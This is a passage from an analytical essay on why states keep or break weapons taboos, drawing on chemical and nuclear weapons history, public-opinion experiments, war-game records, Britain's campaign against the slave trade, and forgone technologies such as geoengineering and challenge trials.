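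Devereaux also compares gas with other weapons that campaigners have tried to ban. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which their armies expected to need. Yet when he wrote, the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its chemical stockpile, and Russia claimed to have destroyed all of its own. He infers that great powers accept a ban only after a weapon has stopped being useful to them. But gas carries a heavier stigma than landmines do, which could also explain the difference. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which gas would have been useful.

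### Weak armies and unprotected targets

An army gains from gas only to the extent that gas works better than its other weapons. In the breach condition, *G* is therefore close to zero for an army with guided bombs and fast armoured divisions, and larger for an army without them. Devereaux expects the armies that use gas to be mostly weak ones fighting enemies who have no masks.

In the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, Iraq turned to gas after its attempt at a fast-moving war failed. It used gas to stop massed infantry assaults and later to prepare its own attacks. Meselson thinks gas may have worked locally, especially by frightening poorly trained volunteers, but had only a minor effect on the outcome. Iraq had far more tanks, artillery and aircraft, while some Iranian units lacked enough rifles and Iran's military spending fell by more than half between 1984 and 1987. Still, the programme did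 not need to achieve much to justify its cost, because it took less than 2 per cent of Iraq's military spending over a decade, according to a CIA estimate quoted in *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons* (O'Brien and Stein, 2018).

Syria fits too, because President Bashar al-Assad's army had few guided weapons and was fighting rebels who sheltered in buildings and tunnels. O'Brien and Stein report that it can take 147 unguided artillery shells to destroy one moderately sized building, and that most people sheltering inside would probably survive a bombardment. Gas only has to land nearby, because it seeps indoors and collects in low places. It also terrified civilians, which suited a government punishing whole districts for harbouring rebels. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, cites American officials who believed the government used gas at Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017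 because it was short of soldiers and a rebel offensive was threatening an important air base.

Assad also had reason to expect only a mild punishment. O'Brien and Stein argue that the United States kept its strikes small to avoid a clash with Russian forces in Syria. It fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Sheikhoun attack, and Syria carried out another gas attack a year later. In 2013, Price argued that the outcry over Syria's first large attack was strengthening the taboo, because it pushed the government into joining the treaty banning chemical weapons. The later attacks weaken that argument, since Syria had secretly kept some of its weapons.

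Meselson finds that in every war since 1918 in which an army used gas, the victims at first had no masks. That strongly supports the uselessness explanation, but Price and Tannenwald read the same pattern differently. Governments had long treated the ban as a rule for wars among "civilised" nations. Italy defended its gas attacks on Ethiopia in 1935–36 by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, answered criticism by saying that his listeners lived on a civilised continent. The people without masks were often also the people whom others excluded from the norm's protection, so we cannot tell from the list of victims alone whether the lack of masks or the exclusion mattered more.

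France's war in Indochina is hard to fit to either reading. The French were fighting colonial subjects who could not retaliate with gas, yet Price and Tannenwald list the war among those in which nobody used chemical weapons. Devereaux argues that modern armies in general have something better, but France lost the war. Guerrillas scattered through jungle may have been poor targets for gas, although Cross thinks insurgents are the kind of enemy poison works against.

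Cross's main example is Rhodesia, where a white-minority government under international sanctions was losing a guerrilla war in the 1970s. A small team used simple equipment and easily available farm and industrial chemicals to make poisons to kill guerrillas the army could not find. If the Rhodesian sources are reliable, the poisons at times killed or injured more guerrillas than conventional operations did. Cross found no evidence that officials even discussed how other countries would react. Rhodesia had little reputation left to lose, and its leaders' own aversion to poison was evidently not strong enough to stop them.

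Cross concludes that the norm collapses when a government is fighting for survival. He also reports an opposing view from Chris Quillen, who studied the Arab states that used gas and argues that they turned to it only after conventional forces had failed in long and costly wars. This suggests that the norm had been holding them back. Both could be right, because a norm can delay the use of a weapon without being strong enough to prevent it. The weak realist claim would also lead us to expect this.

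### Caves, tunnels and General Marshall

In the Pacific war, Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels that bombs and shells could hardly reach, which made them an obvious target for gas. Price and Tannenwald believe that gas would have been enormously effective there, and that the United States held back without facing any threat of retaliation in kind. Meselson's analysis supports the view that gas was suited to attacking caves and tunnels, provided the defenders lacked working masks. The claim about retaliation is too simple for most of the war, because American gas attacks in the Pacific might have led Germany to use gas in Europe. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that danger.

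By then General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, was proposing to use gas on Japanese troops still holding out in caves and bunkers that the advance had bypassed. The historian Richard Frank, in *Choices among Weapons of Mass Destruction*, writes that President Truman rejected the idea, citing Roosevelt's pledge to use gas only in retaliation. Accounts of Truman's response differ, but the United States did not use gas.

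This restraint is hard to attribute to general humanity. In 1944 Roosevelt approved the bombing of railway yards in French and Belgian cities, although his advisers expected it to kill many friendly civilians. By 1945 American bombers were burning Japanese cities, and in August they dropped two atomic bombs. Frank calls the ban on gas the one strong moral barrier that remained. He also suggests, though nobody can test this, that officials might not have used the atomic bomb if they had understood that its radiation sickens people much as gas does. A government that burned cities but would not gas soldiers in caves was not deciding by the number of deaths alone. The gains also differed. Clearing some bypassed caves would not have ended the war, and Truman may have thought the gain too small to justify breaking Roosevelt's pledge.

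Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, explains Marshall's willingness to use gas with psychological research on "protected values", which people resist trading for other things. A person may refuse to break a taboo for money or convenience but consider it when obeying the taboo would violate another serious duty. For Marshall, that duty was to protect American soldiers' lives. Dolan concludes that such a conflict can stop a taboo from restraining an individual, and that the state's actions may then depend on how many other people see the same conflict. In the breach condition, *M*, the actor's own aversion, can therefore fall sharply when breaking the norm looks like a duty, so an official with no selfish motive may be more willing to break it than one would expect from the formula.

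*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. About 24 per cent supported using gas on Japan first, and another 67 per cent supported it only in retaliation. It is striking that three-quarters did not favour using gas first, since Japan had already used it in China and these soldiers might have to fight their way into the caves. But they would also have been the victims of any Japanese reply. Soldiers exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons, perhaps because the experience made gas seem more repellent or simply made them more afraid of it.

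The Vietnam War also suggests that gas was useful in battle, even to one of the world's most modern armies. The United States used large quantities of CS, a tear gas, together with ordinary munitions. Meselson says that CS made conventional weapons more effective against people without masks, and rejects the idea that this use was a humane alternative to killing. But the United States used only a kind of gas that it could describe as riot control. Devereaux leaves non-lethal gases out of his essay, and Price and Tannenwald list Vietnam as a war without chemical weapons.

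### Did the norm make gas useless?

Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared for chemical warfare partly because of the norm. If they are right, the weapons' apparent uselessness was partly an effect of the norm rather than its cause. Price goes further, saying that gas has not lived up to its terrible reputation partly because of the taboo. An army that regards a weapon as improper is unlikely to train hard with it or look for the situations in which it works best.

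Jeffrey Legro's 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?* compares the use of gas in the Second World War with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also tried to restrict. Legro found that each military's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, predicted wartime choices better than the international norms did. The American submarine campaign shows that even a clear rule may have little effect. The United States had agreed that a submarine must search a merchant ship and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. According to Frank, the head of the navy had decided by September 1941 to abandon this rule within a week of any war with Japan, without waiting for a Japanese violation to justify it.

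Legro's finding is a problem for both schools. If military culture determines which weapons look useful, usefulness is not the plain material fact that realists need. But these cultures were not international norms either. The norm against gas may have influenced them, or officers may have learned to distrust gas in the trenches, where it failed to break the stalemate. For armies with that experience, the second explanation is at least as plausible, because the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas, not preparations to use it.

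The Cold War better shows what gas could do for armies that took it seriously. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents. Chemists in several countries had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 and found nothing better than the nerve and blister agents already in the stockpiles. Studies for the US Army in the 1960s concluded that gas was generally much less effective than conventional weapons against trained troops with modern protection.

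Supporters of chemical weapons then looked for special targets. One American project, the Bigeye bomb, would have sprayed a nerve agent over damaged runways to make repair crews work in hot protective suits. Meselson points out that the defender could send more workers, while the attacker would risk expensive aircraft and their crews. The norm may have held back preparations before 1939, but it explains these results poorly. Only a few modern armies have acquired chemical weapons, but nearly all issue gas masks, so they have not trusted the norm alone to protect their soldiers.

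## What surveys and war games show when breaking the norm pays

Survey experiments let researchers raise *G*, the gain from breach, while keeping the rest of the situation the same. Researchers write a news story about an imaginary war, give slightly different versions to people chosen at random, and compare their answers. Historians cannot do this with real wars, for example by rerunning the Korean War with a bigger American stockpile or the Vietnam War without the risk of Chinese intervention.

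### From al-Qaeda to Iran

The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the best-known early experiment, *Atomic Aversion*, in 2013. They asked Americans to imagine an attack on an al-Qaeda laboratory for building atomic weapons, and varied how much more likely a nuclear strike was than a conventional one to destroy it. Americans were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these worked better. Under a taboo, this should have made little difference, because people would have ruled out the nuclear option before comparing it with anything. The three concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judges it mainly by its military results.

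The choice of target may have raised support for the strike. Someone who dreads nuclear explosions could support a strike on terrorists who are building a bomb, to prevent a worse explosion later. A war in which the enemy has no bomb is a better test of the norm because it removes that reason.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) described such a war in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. Earlier polls seemed to show that Americans had changed their minds about nuclear weapons since 1945, but respondents in those polls had not faced Truman's choice (Stanford News, 2017). In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a story in which Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, in which case about 20,000 Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The United States would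 eventually win either way.

In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan reported that about 60 per cent of respondents supported the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent still did when it would kill 2 million. Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes the conclusion that public opinion is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use in wartime.

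The study involves two norms, one against nuclear weapons and one against deliberately killing civilians. According to the History News Network, more respondents approved of a conventional bombing campaign like the one against Tokyo in March 1945 than of the nuclear strike, which suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons as such. But most respondents would accept mass killing by either method, so the norm against killing civilians did not stop them either.

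Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) compared them with British, French and Israeli citizens. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and to target civilians, the British were the least, and the French and Americans were in between, at about the same level. In each country a majority or nearly a majority would support using nuclear weapons when they worked better than conventional ones. Support fell when more civilians would die, an effect that is barely visible in the two American figures for Iran.

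### More soldiers at risk

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varied the number of American soldiers at risk, which Sagan and Valentino had kept fixed. In September and October 2024 they put a version of the Iran story to 2,957 American adults, split roughly evenly between men and women and between Democrats and Republicans. Most respondents read that continuing the ground war would kill a specific number of Americans, ranging from 100 to 40,000 across versions. Some read only that the war was causing political tension and public opposition at home. The nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half of the versions and 2 million in the others.

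When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the ground war and 14.8 per cent preferred the larger one. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than 20 per cent chose the nuclear strike, although even the smaller one would kill 1,000 Iranian civilians for each American it saved. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, support reached 35.9 per cent for the larger strike and 50 per cent for the smaller, so half of the respondents still rejected the smaller strike when it would kill two and a half civilians for each soldier saved.

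These figures are lower than those from 2015, but that does not show the norm had grown stronger. Sagan's figures measure support for a decision to use the bomb, whereas Slovic and colleagues asked people which option they would prefer, and someone can support a decision without preferring it. The samples also differed.

Support for a nuclear strike varied greatly with personal attitudes. Slovic and colleagues asked eight questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer, meant to measure how punitive people were. The most punitive third or so were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to favour a nuclear strike, and more than 40 per cent of them would have used one to save 100 soldiers. Even in the least punitive group, 29 per cent supported the smaller strike when 40,000 soldiers were at risk.

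### Does aversion fall as the gain rises?

One could read these results as showing that people's aversion shrinks as the gain grows. There is a simpler explanation. In the breach condition from the middle position, a person favours the strike when

*M* < *G* − (*pS* + *R* + *L*),

where *M* is the person's own aversion and the terms in brackets are the expected punishment, the loss of reputation and the loss from setting a precedent. Suppose these three losses are zero, and that three people have aversions equal to the value of saving 50, 5,000 and 50,000 soldiers. If the strike would save 100 soldiers, only the first favours it. If it would save 8,000, the second does too. Support has doubled, but nobody's aversion has changed.

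Each respondent saw only one casualty figure, so the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which aversion itself falls. The simpler explanation is enough to support the weak realist claim that, for many members of the public, norms give way when the stakes are high. The implications for the strong claim that *M* is zero are less clear. The people who still refused at 40,000 gave up a large gain, but some may have been thinking of America's reputation or of what other nuclear states would do next.

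Some respondents in the same study read that the bomb would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, and others that it would reduce them from 8,000 to zero. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but the first got less support, which shows that people were not simply comparing a gain with a fixed limit.

Slovic and colleagues then asked everyone to choose between the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill 2 million. Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose only from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, it rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. One respondent who accepted the smaller strike wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain".

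By then both groups had the same three options, so neither the gain nor the number of deaths can explain why their support for nuclear use differed by almost eight percentage points. The people who had first considered killing 2 million apparently found killing 100,000 easier to accept, though a stable aversion would not depend on the order of the questions.

### Can a survey weaken the norm it measures?

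Charli Carpenter, an expert on the laws of war, thought Sagan and Valentino's result did not fit what researchers knew about American attitudes. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) reran one of Sagan and Valentino's main questions with variations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong. Carpenter and Montgomery expect that a majority would oppose it in a real war.

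UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, reports that people who knew the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect war victims, were less likely to approve of striking a city. Respondents who had to think about law and ethics before answering were also much less likely to approve, even if they did not know the law or did not agree with the norm.

Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020), in *Breaking Bad?*, go further and argue that such surveys can do harm. Some people who are asked whether they would favour a war crime may conclude that it is a legitimate choice. Carpenter and her colleagues found that such questions worsened Americans' understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Telling people about earlier survey findings could also increase support for war crimes.

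The answers people give after thinking about ethics may not be their real opinions, because a question about ethics may hint at the answer the researcher wants. In a real crisis, some politicians and journalists would talk about the law, and others would talk about dead American soldiers. The result would depend partly on who was more persuasive. This fits the constructivist view that norms work through argument, but a norm that people have to be reminded of is not a taboo.

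The norm Carpenter and Montgomery studied also protects civilians from any weapon, so someone who holds it firmly might still accept a precise nuclear strike on a remote military base.

More recently, during a crisis with Iran, UMass Amherst reported on a survey of Americans with military training. Among those who wanted limits on nuclear use, 62 per cent would allow it only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. Carpenter thinks the data suggest that the taboo may be getting stronger. But the respondents were choosing general rules, without having to weigh them against the loss of 20,000 soldiers.

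### When an ally uses the bomb

American leaders often worried that a nuclear strike would drive away their allies. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, quotes Dulles's warning that using the bomb over the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 "would surely cost us our allies". This is *R*, the loss of reputation, in the breach condition. Surveys can help show whether allied publics would really be as appalled as these leaders feared.

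Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, using scenarios like the war with Iran and the terrorist laboratory and varying which country used the bomb. Respondents were no less willing to support a nuclear attack by an ally or partner than one by their own government, and no more likely to call it immoral. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out.

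Support was lower when the attacker was neither an ally nor a partner. It was also lower when such a country used conventional weapons, so the difference probably reflects distrust of outsiders rather than a nuclear norm. Schwartz attributes the pattern to people's loyalty to their own group, which they see as including friendly countries.

If he is right, leaders may have overestimated *R*, at least among friendly publics. But a leader who expects outrage will hold back even if none would come. Governments might also react more sharply than their citizens, because they have to think about their own bases and treaties.

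None of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons. Schwartz notes that studies with nuclear-armed targets find more opposition. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. That is an easier test for a norm, because the respondents also had reason to fear retaliation. Schwartz accepts that his scenarios were hard tests, since they stressed the benefits of a strike. He sees the fact that many people still refused as evidence of a real norm, though one weaker than a taboo.

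### Officials in war games

In a Belfer Center seminar, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Reid Pauly objected that members of the public do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He therefore studied people closer to the decision. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the declassified records of 26 war games that the American government held between 1958 and 1972. Senior officials and officers played out imaginary crises, some against opponents with nuclear weapons and some against opponents without them, and afterwards explained their choices.

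The records contain the players' own reasons for not using nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarises Pauly's count of the games in which each reason came up:

| Reason | Games |
|---|---|
| Deterrence, mainly fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Practicality, meaning no military need | 9 |
| Reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Precedent | 1 |

A game could appear in more than one row. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only reason in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared with another reason. Ludvik concludes that if a taboo existed, most policymakers hardly shared it.

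Realists can reasonably claim the first two rows. The eight games in which reputation came up are harder to assign, because both schools use reputation in their explanations. But the count is weak evidence that the players themselves felt the aversion a taboo implies.

Ludvik also criticises the evidence. The online appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, which NATO watched without intervening, the players' decision not to use nuclear weapons needs no theory to explain it. Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' remarks debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited action and also doubted that they could prevent escalation. Pauly counted this only as deterrence, although the doubt about the weapons' role concerns practicality.

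The most useful game for testing realism may be DETEX. Its designers raised *G* and lowered *p* by making small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible and minimising the risk of using them. The players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. This looks like a judgement that the weapons were useless, and it shows how hard it can be to persuade experienced people that a nuclear strike would bring a benefit. Survey respondents, by contrast, usually have to take the benefit as given.

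Counting moral remarks can also miss moral motives. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of war games played at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, reports that many people who worked there had lived through or fled the Second World War, and that few took nuclear war lightly. If, as the title suggests, people can make moral choices without describing them that way, then moral motives played a part in at least three of the 26 games, and possibly more.

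Pauly also found that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. So surveys of the public may exaggerate how willing leaders would be to use nuclear weapons. The officials may not have been cautious for moral reasons, since they probably knew more than the students about what could go wrong.

### Who puts the option on the table?

Players in a war game know that nobody will die. Still, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games that Schelling designed, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed how realistic the games were. But *Politically Unthinkable*, an article on nuclear scenarios, argues that their designers tend to leave out how hard it is politically to cross the nuclear threshold. A survey respondent can approve a nuclear strike by ticking a box, while a president would need advisers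 willing to propose one and would have to defend it to Congress, allies and the public.

The Iran experiment skips much of that difficulty by telling respondents that the president is already considering a nuclear strike, which can make the strike look like a normal choice. If a norm works mainly by stopping staff from preparing the option or advisers from raising it, this setup removes most of the norm's effect before the first question. In 1968, for example, Washington shut down Westmoreland's study of nuclear options before anyone had to approve or reject a strike.

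This defence of the taboo needs its own evidence, or it could become an excuse for ignoring every unwelcome survey. Historians can look for that evidence in which options planners prepared and which they left out. The experiment by Slovic and colleagues indirectly supports the defence by showing that the options people see affect how many choose a nuclear strike. The researchers warn that advisers could manipulate a president in this way, even without meaning to, and recommend that every list of nuclear options include a real non-nuclear one.

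But a norm is fragile if it depends on no one proposing to break it. The surveys describe a situation in which a determined president or general has already put the option forward, and the public's aversion may not be enough to stop it.

### Is fear of precedent a norm?

In *Atomic Aversion*, Americans who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared that other states would follow the example and one day attack the United States or its allies. Press, Sagan and Valentino treat this fear as a concern about consequences. In the 2024 survey, some people who preferred the ground war gave the same reason, while others wrote that killing civilians was wrong even if avoiding it meant more American soldiers would die.

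Fear of precedent depends on a norm in the sense of a shared expectation, because a state can set a bad example only if others are holding back and might stop. But someone who fears precedent is weighing a future loss against a present gain, which fits the idea of a tradition that states keep for self-interested reasons rather than a taboo. In the breach condition, this fear therefore belongs in *L*, not in *M*.

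But officials raised precedent in only one of Pauly's 26 games, and Tannenwald found little concern about it in the Korean War records. Perhaps the tradition was still too young, since the games began only thirteen years after Hiroshima. Or perhaps precedent mostly occurs to people who have time to reflect and are not trying to win a war. Researchers could test how much it matters by adding a sentence to the story saying that another country has already used a nuclear weapon. People who object only to setting the precedent should then become more willing to support a strike, while people who think a strike is wrong should not.

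## Has restraint held when it was expensive?

Survey respondents who reject a nuclear strike on Iran don't give up anything themselves. To refute the strong realist claim that norms have no effect on what states do, we need cases where real actors gave up a large gain even though nobody was threatening them.

Three questions help to sort the candidate cases: whether the gain was large, whether the actor that held back could have kept it or most of it would have gone to other people, and whether a rival stood to take what the actor gave up. Rivalry matters because realists expect it to break restraint fastest. A country that forgoes a profit is poorer, and if a competitor takes that profit, the country also loses relative power.

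### Britain and the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to stop everyone else's. It had a lot to lose, since British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain nearly 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mainly of disease.

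Very little of this was government spending. The navy, the diplomacy and the courts cost 0.05 per cent of national income a year, and the £20 million that Parliament paid slave owners when it abolished colonial slavery in 1833 adds 0.09 per cent. The largest losses came from the slave trade itself, including the supply of goods to slave traders (0.55 per cent), and from reduced exports to the West Indies (0.54 per cent). These are the gains from breach that Britain gave up, and they are harder to estimate than a naval budget because they depend on how much business Britain would have done if it had continued the trade.

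Rivals took much of that business. American, French and Spanish traders moved into the African markets that the British had left. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent by 1850.

No foreign power was pressing Britain to do this, and several resented it. The French and the Americans suspected that British searches of slave ships were a way to control the seas, and there was a war scare with the United States in 1841. In 1850 Britain fought a short undeclared war against Brazil, burning slave ships in Brazilian harbours. At the campaign's peak, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan summarised in Marginal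 Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

Kaufmann and Pape test several realist explanations. Britain's bases were poorly placed for controlling the seas, because its stations in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important trade routes and had almost no use except against slavers. Britain is also unlikely to have been trying to deny its competitors the new slaves it had given up itself, because by the late 1830s almost the only British people who would have gained from that were the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence.

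Britain also knew about the expense, because opponents publicised it at every step. A group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 while saying that they expected to lose exports to Africa. Paying the slave owners was projected to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years.

Fear of revolt explains part of the record better. Enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled in 1831, and the next year the abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons of civil war in the colonies. That gave Parliament a practical reason to free the slaves in Britain's own colonies, but it doesn't explain why Britain spent decades chasing Spanish and Brazilian slave ships.

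### Had slavery stopped paying?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the British sugar colonies had been in irreversible decline since the American War of Independence, that only protection in the British market kept them going, and that industrial Britain no longer wanted to pay for it. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote. If he was right, Britain gave up something that had already lost its value, and the case is not evidence against realism.

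Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, answered that Britain abolished the slave trade when its slave system was at the height of its potential. David Brion Davis describes the evidence in a review for The New York Review of Books. Trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The region's share of British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s, and its long decline began well after Parliament had cut off the supply of African labour. Shortly before abolition, Britain had also acquired Trinidad and Demerara, which had rich land and too few workers to farm it.

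Davis thinks Drescher undercut a vital part of Williams's argument but points out that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the colonies were declining. Their belief matters because politicians act on the gain they expect.

Ryden's *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition, 1783-1807* (2009) offers a reason for the belief. In 1806 a glut made sugar prices collapse, and the planters asked for subsidies. The prime minister, Lord Grenville, could then tell the House of Lords that the planters were ruining themselves by buying more slaves to grow sugar nobody needed. Ryden argues that this persuaded enough peers to change their minds. Andreas Fahrmeir, who reviewed the book, finds the argument plausible but notes that economics played little part in the Commons debates. A glut might explain why the bill passed in 1807, but not why Britain was still paying for the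 campaign in the 1850s, after watching Cuba and Brazil prosper.

Williams also made a more modest argument, which Drescher's trade figures weaken less. Brandon (2017), in *From Williams's Thesis to Williams Thesis*, finds it in Williams's 1938 doctoral thesis. There Williams concentrated on the conflict between free traders and protected colonial interests, and argued that economic conditions determined how much influence humanitarian ideas could have. This resembles the weak realist claim, since it implies that conviction matters only when the economy allows. But it also implies that conviction had some influence.

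### Why Parliament kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape attribute the policy to religion and party politics. The core of the abolitionist movement was made up of Dissenters, Protestants such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers who worshipped outside the Church of England. Many of them believed that God punished whole nations, and that slavery was part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, which discriminated against them. They could accept heavy losses because they thought England's soul was at stake.

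The abolitionists in Parliament, nicknamed the Saints, were never a majority, so they needed help from politicians who cared less about slavery. In ordinary logrolling, factions trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The Saints would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade. A party that helped them could gain only popularity or legitimacy. Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll". In 1807 abolition let conservatives look responsive to the public without reforming Parliament itself. After the reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties was between 4 and 16 per cent of the vote, so a government that abandoned the campaign risked losing office.

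Many ministers probably cared mainly about re-election, but abolition won votes only because a large bloc of voters thought slavery was a sin. Realism is a theory about states, and the British state gave up wealth and antagonised other naval powers because of that belief. Gwee and Tan analysed the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and, according to Marginal Revolution, also found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols.

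The restraint had limits, which support the weak realist claim. British consumers paid at least £5 million extra a year for sugar because of duties that protected free-grown colonial sugar against cheaper slave-grown sugar. In 1841 a Whig government fell after proposing to equalise the duties. Parliament equalised them in 1846, after consumers and free traders had mobilised. Demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

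Britain also kept buying cotton, which its textile industry depended on, and slaves grew almost all of that cotton until the end of the American Civil War. As Davis notes in The New York Review of Books, British capital, credit, insurance and manufactured goods helped make the illegal slave trade profitable. Many people who could have made money from the trade had not given it up willingly. Parliament had banned it, and some of them evaded the ban.

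### Three technologies people held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, has looked for more recent cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because it would harm others. The group has investigated three cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough figures for the value at stake.

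The largest example is geoengineering, in particular spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Governments say nobody has shown it to be safe, but the research that might show this has hardly begun. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, so public funders rarely pay for experiments, and environmental groups campaign against the few proposed. In 2011 a British funding council postponed a test that would only have sprayed a little water from a tethered balloon.

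Writing about geoengineering was long taboo among scientists, who published only one or two papers on it a year before 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo by publishing one himself, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. The restraint on experiments lasted longer. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that the field was still limited to modelling and a handful of small outdoor tests.

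Some national governments have forgone cheaper or cleaner electricity by restricting nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that some countries have lost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and between 1,000 and 10,000 lives, mostly because they instead burned fuels that pollute the air. Italy turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The United States kept its reactors, but according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety rules made new ones about ten times as expensive to build.

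It is hard to say how much of this was restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says American hopes for nuclear power have repeatedly failed because of construction delays, cost overruns, safety concerns and radioactive waste. A utility that cancels a reactor because it costs too much is following its interests. But as with poison gas, the opposition may have helped create the disadvantage. AI Impacts argues that reactors were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and protest reduced the number being built and so slowed the learning. American attitudes have since softened, and the Carnegie Endowment counts technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres among the main drivers of nuclear power's revival. Opposition may be weakening now because some wealthy buyers have a lot to gain.

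The last case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. An ordinary trial must wait for enough participants to catch the disease by chance. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. AI Impacts values the loss at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Yet nobody ran such a trial for Covid until several vaccines had been approved.

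Ethics boards, which have to approve medical research on people, enforced this restraint. According to AI Impacts, their incentives are lopsided, because the public will blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. A drug company that went ahead without a board's permission would probably have lost its standing in medicine and its chance of official approval. Because the companies faced this threat, we can infer little about their scruples from their restraint. Some experts also doubt that much was lost. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke notes that the United States managed to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine.

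### Who would have kept the gain?

The trillions in these estimates are mostly benefits to the world as a whole, not to the people making the decisions. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It cannot tell whether the real temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion.

The gap is clearest for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year beyond what its existing climate policies achieve. For an economy the size of America's, that is roughly 0.03 per cent of national income, compared with the 1.8 per cent that Britain gave up. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10 billion to $25 billion a year in profit, so they could perhaps afford geoengineering, but they would risk a backlash in their main markets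 for a marginal benefit.

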